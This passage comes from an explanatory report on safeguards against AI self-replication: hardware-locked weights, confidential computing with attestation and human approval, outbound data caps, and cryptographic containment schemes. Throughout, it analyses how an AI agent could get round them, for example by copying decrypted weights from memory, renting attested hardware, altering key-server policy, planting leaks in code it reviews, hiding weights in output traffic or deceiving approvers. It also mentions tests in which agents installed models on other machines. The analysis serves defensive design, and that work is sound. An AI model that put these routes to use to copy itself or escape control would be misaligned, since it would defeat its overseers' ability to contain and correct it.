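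In ordinary encryption, a key with 15% of its bits wrong is useless, because even one wrong bit turns the whole file into noise. Neural networks tolerate small errors, which weakens a lock built from the network itself. A nearly correct key produces a network that almost works, so an attacker can tell when a guess is closer. These tests used small image classifiers, so they do not show how the same locks would behave in a large language model. But a designer who wants to protect such a model has little reason to choose a home-made lock over standard encryption.

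### Weights that work only on certain chips

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tried "soft" locks, which make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware, and "hard" locks, which make it useless there.

The soft locks exploit the shortcuts that different chips support. Some chips run faster when the developer has pruned the model, which means setting its less important weights to zero. Others run faster when each weight takes up fewer bits. Clifford and colleagues trained models to do well at a permitted setting and badly at a forbidden one. Training normally reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. They instead reduced

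loss at the permitted setting + λ × (ε − loss at the forbidden setting)²

where ε is a high target, 5 in their tests, and λ, set to 1, controls how much the second part counts. The sum is smallest when the model is accurate at the first setting and reliably wrong at the second.

A locked vision transformer scored 99% on a test with ten classes of photograph at the permitted setting and 10%, no better than chance, at the forbidden one. BERT, an early language model, fell from 93% to 50% on a test with two possible answers. The method failed when both settings used eight bits per weight and differed only in how those bits represented a number, because the model then scored about 50% even at the permitted setting.

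Attackers who had training data could undo some of these locks. When the forbidden setting removed half of the weights, retraining for about five passes through the data restored most of the accuracy. When it removed 5% or 25%, retraining did not bring the image models back to the level of an unlocked model. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights recovered much of the accuracy with far less work than retraining. An attacker can also imitate the permitted hardware in software. This roughly halved the speed of OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The slowdown might discourage a commercial rival, but it would not stop an AI from copying itself.

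For a hard lock, Clifford and colleagues measure a property of the chip as a fingerprint, turn it into a key and use the key to scramble the weights. Their test model, a small image classifier called ResNet18, scored 95.4% with the right fingerprint and 10%, the level of chance, with any other. Unscrambling took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time when the model loaded and added nothing to the time needed for each answer. The unscrambling time would grow in proportion to the model's size.

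They proposed three fingerprints and built programs to generate the first two. The first counts how many clock cycles a graphics processor takes to repeat a set of additions. This fingerprint has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. At 0.3 seconds a guess, one processor could try them all on the small model in under four days. An attacker could skip the search by measuring another card of the same type, since the fingerprint identifies a product line rather than one card. For the same reason, the lock would not stop an agent that rented the same type of processor elsewhere.

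The second fingerprint comes from tiny rounding errors in the chip's arithmetic. It differs between processor models, but also between software versions, so an update could lock out the owner. The third would be a PUF that uses the start-up pattern of the processor's memory. For this, Clifford and colleagues rely on other researchers' earlier measurements, which suggest that it could identify a single chip and provide more than 256 bits, far too many to guess. Its estimated error rate is 5%, so the owner would need to correct the errors to get the same key each time. Clifford and colleagues also expect problems from ageing chips, minor hardware revisions and new drivers.

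All of this assumes an attacker who has the locked file but no authorised chip. An AI agent that tries to copy itself is already running on an authorised chip. In the hard lock, the readable weights appear in the machine's memory every time the model loads, and an agent that controlled the machine could copy them from there. It could also run the program that measures the fingerprint and send out the resulting key. Clifford and colleagues state that none of their mechanisms is secure on its own and recommend combining them with encryption and protected hardware.

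HPNN has the same mismatch. The attack by Li and colleagues requires the locked weights and a working chip to query, and an agent on an authorised machine may well have both. Locks of this kind are therefore better suited to stopping outside thieves than to stopping an agent already running on such a machine.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists hardware-specific models among the tools that governments might use to limit the damage from leaked weights. It rates the technology's readiness as low, which it defines as lacking even working prototypes. That rating is a little too low for the work of Clifford and colleagues, who published working code, but it is fair for the models that matter here, which are far larger. The ResNet18 in the hard-lock test has a little over ten million parameters, about one ten-thousandth as many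 as the Qwen model that Palisade's agents installed.

A lock can also restrict which models a device will run. Chen, Fu and colleagues built DeepAttest, which makes a protected device run only models that carry that device's fingerprint. A protected area of the processor enforces the rule, so deleting a line from the program that loads the model would not remove it. This is the only lock in this group that applies to an agent that installs somebody else's weights, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's tests. A locked device would not run Qwen, which lacks the device's fingerprint. But every ordinary processor would still run it, so the rule protects the owner of one device and does little to stop copying in general.

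### Weights built into silicon

Taalas, a Toronto chip company, has gone further and made the weights part of the chip. In February 2026 it presented a processor with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. Ordinary processors use much of their time and energy fetching weights from memory, which this one mostly avoids. Taalas claims it generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. The model is small, with eight billion parameters, and is the same one GLM-5.2 installed on emulated household devices in Anthropic's experiment.

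The built-in weights cannot change after manufacture. The owner can load a small set of additional weights to adjust the model's behaviour, but a new model needs a new chip. Software on the machine has no file of the built-in weights to send elsewhere, and an agent that breaks in cannot replace the built-in model with its own. An agent that moves only its scaffold to the machine could still send requests to the built-in Llama model.

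The weights of Llama 3.1 8B are also free to download, so the chip does not keep them secret. Building a secret model into a chip would keep its weights from customers, but the designers would need the weights as a file to lay out the circuits, and the factory would receive a design that contains them. A laboratory that could photograph the layers of a finished chip might also recover the weights, though no agent could do so from inside the machine.

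### A chip that runs a model but will not give it up

A less extreme design keeps the weights in rewritable memory but has no command for reading them back. The owner loads a model in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts it internally, then accepts only inputs and returns only outputs. One contributor to the forum debate on "uncopyable" AI had this kind of device in mind. Large models do not fit on one chip, so most of the weights would sit in separate memory chips, and the processor would have to encrypt everything it stored there. This need not slow it much, since a prototype accelerator with such protection lost less than 2% of its speed.

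Such a chip offers much more protection against an AI agent than the locks described above. Even with full control of the host computer, the agent could not copy its own weights, because the readable weights never reach the host. It could still start new sessions on the chip or install some other model elsewhere.

Model weights can still be stolen from a chip that has no read command. Manufacturers build test circuits into chips to find faulty ones, and Potluri and Aysu, in *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, showed that even coarse access to these circuits can be enough to steal a model. A chip's power use and other physical signals also vary with the data it is processing, which can leak information about that data. Meyers (2026), in a dissertation on accelerators built from reprogrammable chips, describes this leakage as a continuing danger, especially where several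 parties share the hardware. An agent would have to recruit a person to carry out attacks that need probes and a workbench, but it may find leakage on shared hardware easier to exploit if it can take the measurements with software.

An attacker can also copy a locked model through its outputs, by asking it many questions and training a new model on the answers. *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* (2022) proposes a defence that distorts a network's predictions so that they make poor training material. This could work for a classifier whose user needs only the most likely answer, but the user of a language model needs the text itself, so the developer can't distort it much without spoiling the product. For now the better protection is that copies are expensive and poor, as in Hintze's experiment.

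Barnett and colleagues also discuss chips that can run models but cannot train them efficiently, and they rate that technology's readiness as medium. A chip with both restrictions would not release its model or efficiently train a successor, so the agent would have to send the model's outputs to ordinary processors and train the successor there.

### The developer's unlocked master

Even a perfect lock protects only the version that the developer distributes. The developer either starts with an unlocked model or holds everything needed to open the locked one. *RBNN* points out that whoever trains an HPNN must know the key, so the developer's computers contain both the locked weights and the means of using them. Clifford and colleagues lock a model that has already been trained. They note that the developer no longer needs the unlocked version afterwards, which is true if the only aim is to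 run that model on the chosen hardware.

A developer has good reasons to keep an unlocked master copy. It needs readable weights to train the model further, test it and adapt it to new hardware. If the lock is tied to individual chips, the developer also needs the master to make a version for each new chip. If it had deleted the master and the only authorised chip failed, the model would be lost. Giving every chip the same key avoids these difficulties, but then a key taken from one customer's chip unlocks every copy sold.

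The unlocked master copy of the weights matters more for self-replication than for piracy. A software pirate usually starts with a product that somebody has bought, but the closed models that most worry safety researchers run on their developers' own servers, often close to where the weights are stored. An agent there would not need to break the lock on a customer's chip if it could reach the master copy.

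Locking can still help a developer that has to put a capable model on other people's hardware. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, calls control over software on a user's own computer "an uphill struggle" and prefers to keep models on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use and withdraw access. But he accepts that a self-driving car can't depend on a constant internet connection. If a company put the same model into a million cars, a good lock could mean that the weights might escape only from a few of the company's own computers, rather than from any of the cars. The company would then need to protect those computers too, starting by encrypting the master copy of the weights.

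## Encrypted weights whose key is released only to verified hardware

A processor needs readable weights to run a model, so a developer that encrypts the master copy must still decrypt it somewhere, but can choose which machines receive the key. In confidential computing, a key server releases the key only to a trusted execution environment (TEE) whose attestation matches the developer's rules. Companies already sell nearly all the parts, but they built them to keep out thieves and prying data-centre owners, which is a slightly different problem from stopping a model that copies itself.

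### One start-up of a protected model

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, sets out a reference design. The weights begin as an encrypted file in ordinary storage, which needs less protection than the machines that run the model. The model's developer normally uses two keys. The first encrypts the weights. The second stays inside the key server and encrypts the first key, which can then be stored in encrypted form next to the weights.

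To start the model, a host computer loads a small program into the TEE. This program contains no secrets and can run any model the developer supplies. As the machine boots, its security hardware computes a short number, called a hash, from each piece of software. The hash changes if anyone alters the software. The hardware then signs the list of hashes to produce the attestation.

The key server checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the hashes match a program version the developer has approved. It then decrypts the weights' key, re-encrypts it so that only the program inside the TEE can read it, and sends it back. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins answering requests.

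Large models run on graphics processors, which have their own memory. Nvidia's H100 was the first of these to support confidential computing, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). The central processor needs a TEE as well, because it handles readable weights on their way to the graphics processor. In the later Blackwell generation, Nvidia fuses a signing key into each chip at the factory, and no software can read the key. Up to eight of these chips can work together over encrypted links. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia advertises the same protection for a full rack of its newer Vera Rubin chips, at close to normal speed.

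Nvidia also publishes a design that lets one company run another company's model without being able to read it. In Nvidia's *Architecture Summary*, the model stays encrypted until the hardware and software pass attestation, and a key-release service then sends the key. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* describes a version that uses attestation and key services sold by the security company Fortanix. A developer could therefore buy everything described so far.

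### Making a human necessary

None of these steps needs a person. The key service in Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* applies an automatic policy that compares the evidence from both processors with reference values. This suits a company that starts servers day and night. But if the policy accepts any genuine chip, an agent that can fetch the encrypted file could copy the model without defeating any protection. It could rent suitable hardware and start the approved program there, and the key service would send the key. The agent would then have a working copy of the model on a new machine, though it would never see the weights. A developer needs a further rule to limit how many machines run a model, because attestation only limits who can read it.

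Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that developers of particularly risky models could keep the key server offline and connect it, automatically or by hand, only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. Connecting it by hand would require a person, but while the server was online, every request that passed the automatic check would receive a key. A stricter rule would require a single-use signature for each new machine, from one person or from a quorum (a minimum number of key holders).

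The human-approval rule also has to be enforced where an attacker can't remove it. If the server holds the complete key and only checks for a human signature, anyone who can edit the server's policy can remove the check, as pirates removed dongle checks from software. A hardware security module that itself enforces the quorum of approvers is stronger, provided that changing the quorum rule requires the same quorum. The developer could also split the key so that part of it exists only in the approvers' tokens.

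*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, the top two levels, SL4 and SL5, should withstand attempts at theft by attackers that range from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels, when it is available, and sets three conditions:

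- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside a TEE and stay there.
- The code inside the TEE must be fixed in advance, audited and signed.

None of these conditions requires a person to approve a start-up. The second in effect puts the key server inside a TEE too. This works well with a quorum, because the server's program can refuse requests that lack enough signatures, and attestation can confirm that nobody has changed the program. It works poorly if the key is split among people, because parts of the key would then be outside the protected hardware.

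Frequent approvals would also wear people out. If a developer had 1,000 machines and each restarted once a week, the approvers would face about 143 requests a day, or one every ten minutes, and would soon stop reading them. A more practical rule would require a quorum only to add a chip to a list of permitted chips, which could then restart without approval. Since self-replication needs a new machine, it would still require human approval, but routine maintenance would not.

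### Physical attacks on protected hardware

This arrangement depends on genuine attestations, and in October 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could forge them with equipment that cost under $1,000, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard and records the encrypted data passing between them. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. The attack takes three minutes according to a description reproduced in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), and about 15 minutes according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

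The attack exploits a trade-off in the design of server chips, which encrypt memory deterministically. The same data in the same place always looks the same once encrypted, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Intel's older chips for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes. The newer method protects up to a terabyte, and a large model needs that kind of space.

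Chuang and colleagues recovered the key used to sign attestations from an Intel machine that had every current update and that Intel's system rated fully trusted. With that key they could sign false attestations for any computer. Without extracting Nvidia's fused key, they also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, so they could pass the check while running work on an unprotected graphics processor. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack also extracted secret keys from AMD's protected machines, including ones with AMD's newest defence.

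An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home, and use that key to get the weights' decryption key from any key server that accepts every genuine chip. The systems that Chuang and colleagues broke were mostly cryptocurrency services that let anyone join with their own hardware. A developer that runs its models only on known machines in guarded buildings is much less exposed, but one that ships encrypted models to customers is nearly as exposed as those services.

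Two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier, but they worked only on servers with an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail* (2025), published on 28 October, Intel replied that the new work did not change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates. Intel has also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing chips with an update. These chips therefore do not by themselves meet RAND's condition on physical attacks, and the building that houses them has to provide the missing protection.

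Operators have begun to respond by checking where a machine is, or by listing specific processors they know are in a safe place. A quorum could control the same list to prevent unapproved copies. But approvers need evidence besides the attestation, such as an inventory of the machines in the building, or they will approve a forged attestation.

### An AI that has only software access

TEE.fail requires someone to fit a device to the motherboard, and an AI that tries to copy itself will usually have no one to do that. It may control the host's operating system, but TEEs are designed to withstand that. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host, the network and the storage. An agent that took over the host would find encrypted files and memory, whereas under the hardware locks of Clifford and colleagues it would find readable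 weights.

TEEs do not always achieve this in practice. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists flaws including CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first software-based attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's server TEE. In 2024 researchers published HyperTheft, which extracts model weights by observing encrypted data. In February 2025 Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code, which could let an attacker load a malicious update. AMD later added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host, which stops software from making the observations that TEE.fail makes with a device.

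Makers can often repair software flaws with updates, so an agent would usually need a new flaw or a developer that was slow to update. For SL5, RAND recommends a team of experts to look for unknown flaws. The developer also has to remove old versions of its own program from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker can run a version with a known flaw, pass attestation and use the flaw to read the weights.

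The key server's settings may be easier to attack than the chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over an administrator's account at a cloud company, finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key, and edits the policy to grant itself permission to decrypt. The attestation system still works, but the attacker has changed the policy it enforces. An agent with a stolen administrator's password could do the same from anywhere. Moving the key server to the developer's own machine or into a TEE removes this risk, but the developer must then build a secure key server, which is difficult.

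Attestation also shows only which program is running, and the approved program might contain a leak. An attacker who controls the computers that build the program can insert one before anyone approves it. AI agents that help write or check the code are especially well placed to do this. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. One defence is for two parties to build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results. This would catch tampering during the build but not a flaw in the source code, which would appear in both versions.

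A model running inside the trusted execution environment might send out text carefully chosen to trigger a bug in the program that handles it. Smaller programs are likely to have fewer such bugs, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to leave out all software that the model does not need.

These protections cover a finished model while it answers requests. To deal with the readable copies left over from training, Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention destroying them once the protected version exists, or training the model inside a TEE as well.

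### If the AI reaches a person or the key

Human help gives an AI several of the options it lacked. A technician could attach a device to a server, and Chuang and colleagues think hobbyists could build one with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An administrator could change the key server's policy. An approver could sign for a new machine, knowingly or because the agent gave a false reason. Requiring several approvers helps if the agent has to corrupt or deceive them separately, but helps less if they all rely on one screen that the agent controls.

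The consequences depend on whom the agent recruits. A dishonest approver can authorise one extra machine. That machine still keeps the weights in protected memory, and the developer can find it in its records and shut it down. A dishonest administrator may be able to release the key in readable form, which would unlock every copy of the encrypted file. The developer could re-encrypt its own files with a new key, but the old key would still unlock copies that had already left its systems.

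A developer should not treat the encrypted file as harmless, even though a thief cannot use it at first. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker may store it for years and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption. They also advise against using one key for too many copies of a model.

### Capping outgoing data

Developers can also slow a theft by limiting the speed of the connection out of the area that holds the weights, which doesn't require identifying a chip or asking anyone for approval. If the limit is low enough, sending the weights out takes so long that someone is likely to notice. Anthropic has adopted such limits because a model's weights are far larger than most other things worth stealing.

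The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which agents installed in Palisade's tests, take up about 119 gigabytes, or 952 billion bits. A connection that carries a gigabit, or one billion bits, every second would transfer them in 952 seconds, which is about 16 minutes. At a megabit a second the transfer would take 952,000 seconds, or about 11 days. The same calculation gives very different results for other things that an agent might send:

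| What the agent sends | Size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of GLM-5.2 | More than 1 terabyte | More than 2 hours | More than 92 days |
| Weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 11 days |
| Text files that define an OpenClaw agent | 50 kilobytes | Less than a thousandth of a second | 0.4 seconds |
| Key for encrypted weights | 32 bytes | Less than a millionth of a second | Less than a thousandth of a second |

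The median company takes ten days to detect an intruder, according to a figure that Air and colleagues cite, which is slightly less than the eleven days the transfer would take. A developer that watches this one connection closely should detect the transfer considerably sooner. The agent could shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. The Qwen file uses about eight bits per weight, and at four bits the transfer would take five to six days, with some loss of model quality.

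A low limit still leaves room for a lot of text. At about four bytes per token, one megabit a second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second. But the limit has to grow with the number of customers. A company that sent out 30 million tokens a second would need nearly a gigabit a second for text alone. An agent that hid parts of the weights in 1% of that traffic could send the whole Qwen file in a little over a day. The developer therefore needs to know what is leaving as well as how much, and to apply the limit to all connections together, or an agent could divide the file among them.

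If the limit is a software setting, an agent with enough control can raise it. A slow cable, or a separate device that administrators cannot reconfigure remotely, would keep the limit in place even if the agent took over every server behind it. Such a limit does not depend on an approver's judgement, so an agent could not get past it by persuasion, though a person could still carry data out on a disk.

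Caps on outbound data and protected keys address different weaknesses. A cap cannot stop a 32-byte key from leaving, so it offers no protection once the encrypted weights are outside. If a developer keeps the encrypted file behind the cap, an agent that steals the key still has to move the file. Neither measure affects an agent that sends out only its scaffold and downloads an open-weight model at the other end. A cap at the edge of a data centre also does not prevent an agent from starting another copy on a machine inside it, though the list of permitted chips would still apply there.

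### What laboratories say they have deployed

Anthropic announced its limits on outgoing data on 22 May 2025, alongside the release of Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections in the company's own policy. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) gives that date for the new safety measures. The company called the limits preliminary and did not state a rate. It expected to lower them until sending out the weights undetected would be very difficult, and thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

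The same announcement described a human gate on model weights. An employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. An agent that had stolen an employee's password would still need the key and the colleague's approval. But the rule, as Anthropic describes it, covers employees who request access, not servers that routinely load models.

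ASL-3 also excludes the risk from sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as those who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic had human employees in mind, but an AI agent that helps run those systems would also fit the definition.

Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, uses protected hardware to keep customers' text private rather than to control copying of models. Its Model Vault Encrypted service runs models inside protected virtual machines and checks them by remote attestation, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains. The service aims to prevent anyone who supplies or operates it, including Cohere, from reading a customer's requests or the model's replies, according to Cohere's *Security Model*. The same hardware could also support a gate on copying.

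Wider use of confidential computing for weights seems some way off. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI security research. Those who rated confidential computing and the management of weight keys thought both highly important, but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. Few people rated any single area, so this is only rough evidence, but Anthropic's work since then also suggests this. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February 2026 the company considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout model development, but in April it chose two other projects.

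One of these projects was a small-scale trial of extreme security, including isolated networks. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) doubted that such networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on the physical security these environments would also need, but it added separate goals for data-centre security. The other project produced a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This can reveal that someone has altered or replaced the model on Anthropic's servers, but it does not cover copies on outside machines.

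Anthropic has also begun to treat its own models as possible insider threats. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems.

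## Encrypted programs that need a trusted device for every step

Confidential computing fails if someone with access to the machine can extract the chip's signing key. Cryptographers have tools that could in principle hide a program even from the owner of the computer running it, which would leave trusted hardware with one small job. In *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano shows how these tools and trusted hardware could be combined. He was writing about minds that run as software. Someone who obtained such a mind's code could run many copies in horrible conditions, or repeatedly reset it to an earlier moment and try something else. Christiano wanted the mind to control its surroundings and decide whether anyone could copy or rewind it. His design is precise enough to examine as a gate on self-replication, although a comment under the piece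 calls it a fun cryptography problem that is "not meant to be Serious Business".

### The obfuscated controller

Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that anyone can run it while its inner workings stay hidden. More exactly, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, no one can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. With some care, a designer can use this property to hide a secret key inside the program.

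Christiano's obfuscated program is a controller that moves the mind forward one step at a time. If S[t] is the mind's state after t steps and C is the fixed rule that updates it, then

(S[t+1], output[t]) = C(S[t], input[t])

The operator never sees S[t], only an encrypted and signed version of it. The controller contains the secret key and does the following at each step:

1. It checks the signature on the stored state.
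2. It decrypts the state.
3. It applies C to the state and the new input.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state, then returns it with the output.

The signature stops the operator from altering the stored state. A language model's state would include its weights and the conversation so far, and neither would be readable outside the controller.

The operator can still save the encrypted state and reuse it with a different input, because the state's signature remains valid and the controller stores nothing beyond the state it receives. Christiano gives the example of an attacker who tries a billion inputs on one snapshot until the mind responds as the attacker wants. Better encryption would not prevent this, because a string of bits that works once will work again. Something outside the program has to record which step comes next.

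### The device that counts

In the simplest version, a small tamper-resistant device holds a signing key and a counter, k. When it receives an input x, it signs the pair (x, k) and adds one to k. The controller accepts an input only if it has the device's signature and the counter value that matches the mind's current step.

If the operator restores a snapshot from step 500 after the mind has reached step 600, the controller needs a signature with the number 500. The device issued only one of those, for the input the mind originally received. The operator can reuse that signature, but this only repeats what happened the first time. Two computers can also run the same mind side by side, but only with identical inputs, so the second copy can't do any separate work.

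The device can be cheap because it only has to sign short messages. One commenter assumed it would sign a hash of each input, since sending it the full inputs would take too much bandwidth. A trusted third party could sign the messages over a network instead, but every new input would then require a round trip.

The rule doesn't suit how companies normally run language models, because each new conversation starts from the same weights and therefore the same state. A developer could treat a whole server as one program and number all its users' messages in a single stream. The device would then limit the number of servers instead of the number of conversations.

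Backups are harder. If the device breaks at step 600, a backup can catch up to that point by repeating the signed inputs, but it can't go further. A developer could authorise a spare device in advance, but anyone with the spare and a backup could then run a second copy. Recovery would therefore need the same safeguards as copying.

To make a permitted copy, the mind needs the public key of a second device. The controller creates a copy that accepts only that device's signatures, while the original keeps using the first device. The key has to belong to a real device. Otherwise an attacker could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and sign any number of different inputs for the same step. Christiano proposes that the manufacturer sign each device's public key and that the mind check this signature, which means the mind has to trust the manufacturer.

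### If a human holds the permission

In Christiano's design, the mind decides whether to make a copy. A gate on self-replication would add a rule that the controller creates a copy only if a human has signed the second device's public key. An attacker could not delete this check the way pirates deleted dongle checks, because the check would be inside the obfuscated program that decrypts the state.

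Using this scheme to contain an AI would also change the adversary. Christiano wants to protect a mind from the people who run it, so he gives it a private home where it can hold encrypted conversations. A developer who feared that an AI might escape would want to inspect it, and obfuscation would make that harder. Christiano also worries that someone could persuade the mind to output its own source code, and suggests that the mind might not be able to inspect its code at all. That restriction becomes essential if the AI wants to replicate, since it could otherwise send out its weights as ordinary output.

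Commenters on the original design worried that a hostile operator could permanently stop a digital person by withholding the new signature the person needs to continue. A human who holds the counter device could stop a dangerous AI in the same way.

As with the chip locks, the developer would have to destroy every unprotected copy, and the AI could still train an imitation of itself or install an open-weight model elsewhere.

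### One hundred simpler devices

Christiano also describes a version with a simpler device, which he thinks would be somewhat easier to build. The device holds two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. A trusted manufacturer gives it a serial number n and stores two signed messages in it, (n, 0) and (n, 1).

The mind's state lists 100 of these devices, which together authorise its next step:

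1. The operator submits the new input and the serial numbers of 100 fresh devices for the following step.
2. The controller applies a hash function to these and outputs the result, a string of 100 bits, as a challenge.
3. The operator asks each device on the current list for the secret that matches its bit in the challenge.
4. The controller checks all 100 signatures before it lets the mind process the input.

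If the operator rewinds the mind and tries a different input, the new challenge will normally differ from the old one in about 50 places. At each of those places the operator needs the secret that the device will no longer reveal.

The exception is a pair of inputs that produce the same challenge. Broken devices make such a pair easier to find because they give up both secrets, so the two challenges have to match only on the honest devices' bits. The attacker can generate new challenges by reordering the fresh devices or changing irrelevant characters in the input. Finding two that match on h bits takes about 2^(h/2) tries, since each new challenge can match any earlier one. If all 100 devices are honest, that is 2^50 tries, or about a million billion. If 60 are broken, the challenges need to match on only 40 bits, which takes 2^20 tries, or about a million.

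These numbers are small for modern computers. If the hash function is public, the attacker can search without using the controller, and a fast graphics card can compute roughly ten billion hashes a second. Rewinding a step that someone else has already taken is harder, because the new challenge must match one particular old one.

| Devices per step | Broken devices | Tries to prepare two matching inputs | Time on one card | Tries to match a step already taken | Time on one card |
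|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2^50 | 31 hours | 2^100 | 4 trillion years |
| 100 | 60 | 2^20 | A ten-thousandth of a second | 2^40 | Just under 2 minutes |
| 640 | 384 | 2^128 | Out of reach | 2^256 | Out of reach |

A designer who expected attackers to break 60% of the devices would therefore need about 640 per step for a comfortable margin. Mixing a secret key into the hash would also help, because the attacker would have to run the slow controller for every try. Each device works only once, so a thousand inputs would use up 100,000 devices in the original design and 640,000 in the stronger one.

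### An encrypted AI with a divided key

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The outputs stay encrypted until someone uses the key, whereas the operator of an obfuscated program can read its outputs. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Christiano suggested running an untrusted AI under FHE, isolated from the key, and showing people only outputs that have passed an automatic test.

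*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a proposal on an AI safety forum, replaces the automatic test with people. Developers would train and run the AI entirely under FHE and divide the key into n parts, called shards. At least m shards would be needed to send the AI readable text or read its replies. An obfuscated program would combine the shards without revealing the whole key to anyone. The shard holders, whose identities would be secret, would monitor the AI's inputs and outputs and destroy their shards if it behaved badly.

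This would gate the use of a copy. An agent could send the encrypted weights to another machine and run them there, but nobody could read the outputs without a quorum of shard holders, even if the holders didn't know the copy existed. Under an m-of-n rule, the holders could disable every copy by destroying n − m + 1 shards. With a 5-of-9 rule, a thief needs five shards to release the AI, and the holders have to destroy five to disable it. With an 8-of-9 rule, the thief needs eight, but accidentally losing two would lock everyone out permanently.

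One critic replied that people can't notice bad behaviour unless they see the decrypted outputs, and then "the humans are the weakest link, not the encryption". The proposer agreed, and claimed only a marginal improvement over a physical kill switch. Another critic thought a shutdown switch for the server room, with keys for several people, would achieve nearly the same thing. That is wrong if the model has already been copied to another building, because the switch wouldn't stop the copy. The first objection is much stronger. An AI is useful only if people act on its outputs, so the people who hold the decryption key have to keep decrypting text that might persuade them to give the AI more freedom.

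*FHE can't save us*, a critique of encrypted containment in general, adds that whoever holds the key to a very capable AI would have a dangerous amount of power. Dividing the key among nations or institutions would reduce that danger, but they would then have to agree on every exchange with the AI.

### The cost of computing on encrypted data

Christiano thought indistinguishability obfuscation would slow a program by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. He therefore suggested obfuscating only the controller and running most of the mind's computation under FHE. He guessed that FHE would eventually be 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computation. With further shortcuts, he would not have been surprised by a total slowdown of only a factor of two, but he also thought a factor of 10 or 10,000 plausible.

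Researchers have since timed encrypted inference on Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model. The software in *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which divides the work among several graphics processors, processed a prompt in 43 seconds. The method for writing replies in *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) took just under 100 seconds per token. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 366 seconds for a 128-token prompt on a single H100 data-centre processor. By November 2026, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had cut the time for a prompt of that length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

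An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes from its memory each second, so reading the model's 16 gigabytes of weights once takes about five milliseconds. Ordinary processing of a short prompt takes at least that long, and probably no more than twice as long. The best single-processor result for encrypted inference is therefore roughly 10,000 to 20,000 times slower. This slowdown is well above Christiano's eventual figure for FHE, but within the range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 given in *FHE can't save us*.

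Even this understates the computation a gate would require, because all four systems encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights readable on the server. Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude protection of the weights. An agent that controlled such a server could copy the weights file as easily as from any other server. If the weights were encrypted too, most of the work would be multiplying one encrypted number by another, which takes substantially more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026). Leaving the prompt readable would save little, because the results become encrypted once the prompt is combined with the weights.

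Memory would also be a problem. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that the Llama model needs 112 terabytes in the form that FHE requires. They reduced this about a hundredfold by exploiting regular patterns in how unencrypted weights are stored. The same method probably wouldn't work on encrypted weights, because encryption is supposed to remove such patterns.

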